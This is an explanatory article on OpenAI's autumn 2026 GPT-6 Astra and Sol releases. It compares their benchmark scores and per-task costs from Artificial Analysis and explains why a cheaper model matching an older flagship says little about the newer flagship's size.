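OpenAI's autumn 2026 models show how quickly a cheaper tier can catch up. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. Within the month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and replaced it seven days later with GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same list price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 Sol four points above GPT-6 Sol and one point below Astra, at $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26. A four-point gain in a week almost certainly came from further training rather than a change in size.

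In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That doesn't mean Sol is 15 percent of Astra's size. Sol's list price per token was a fifth of Astra's, and a larger discount on repeated input, or shorter answers, could explain the rest of the difference. On a set of coding-agent tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often.

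OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same time to replace GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship that Sol had caught up with. The new model scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

Efficient models could match older flagships and still trail new ones whether flagships were growing or shrinking. Suppose better methods halve the size needed for a given score every six months, and a developer's flagship has 1 trillion parameters. A year later, an efficient model with 250 billion parameters matches it. If the developer uses the same methods for its next flagship, that model would perform like one four times its size built with the old methods. It would therefore outperform the efficient model whether it had 500 billion, 1 trillion or 2 trillion parameters, so we can't infer its size from the efficient model's progress.

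Factual tests give a better hint about the size of the current flagships. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge in November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Both belong to tiers that their developers added above their earlier flagships in 2026, and a larger parameter count is one plausible reason for their lead.
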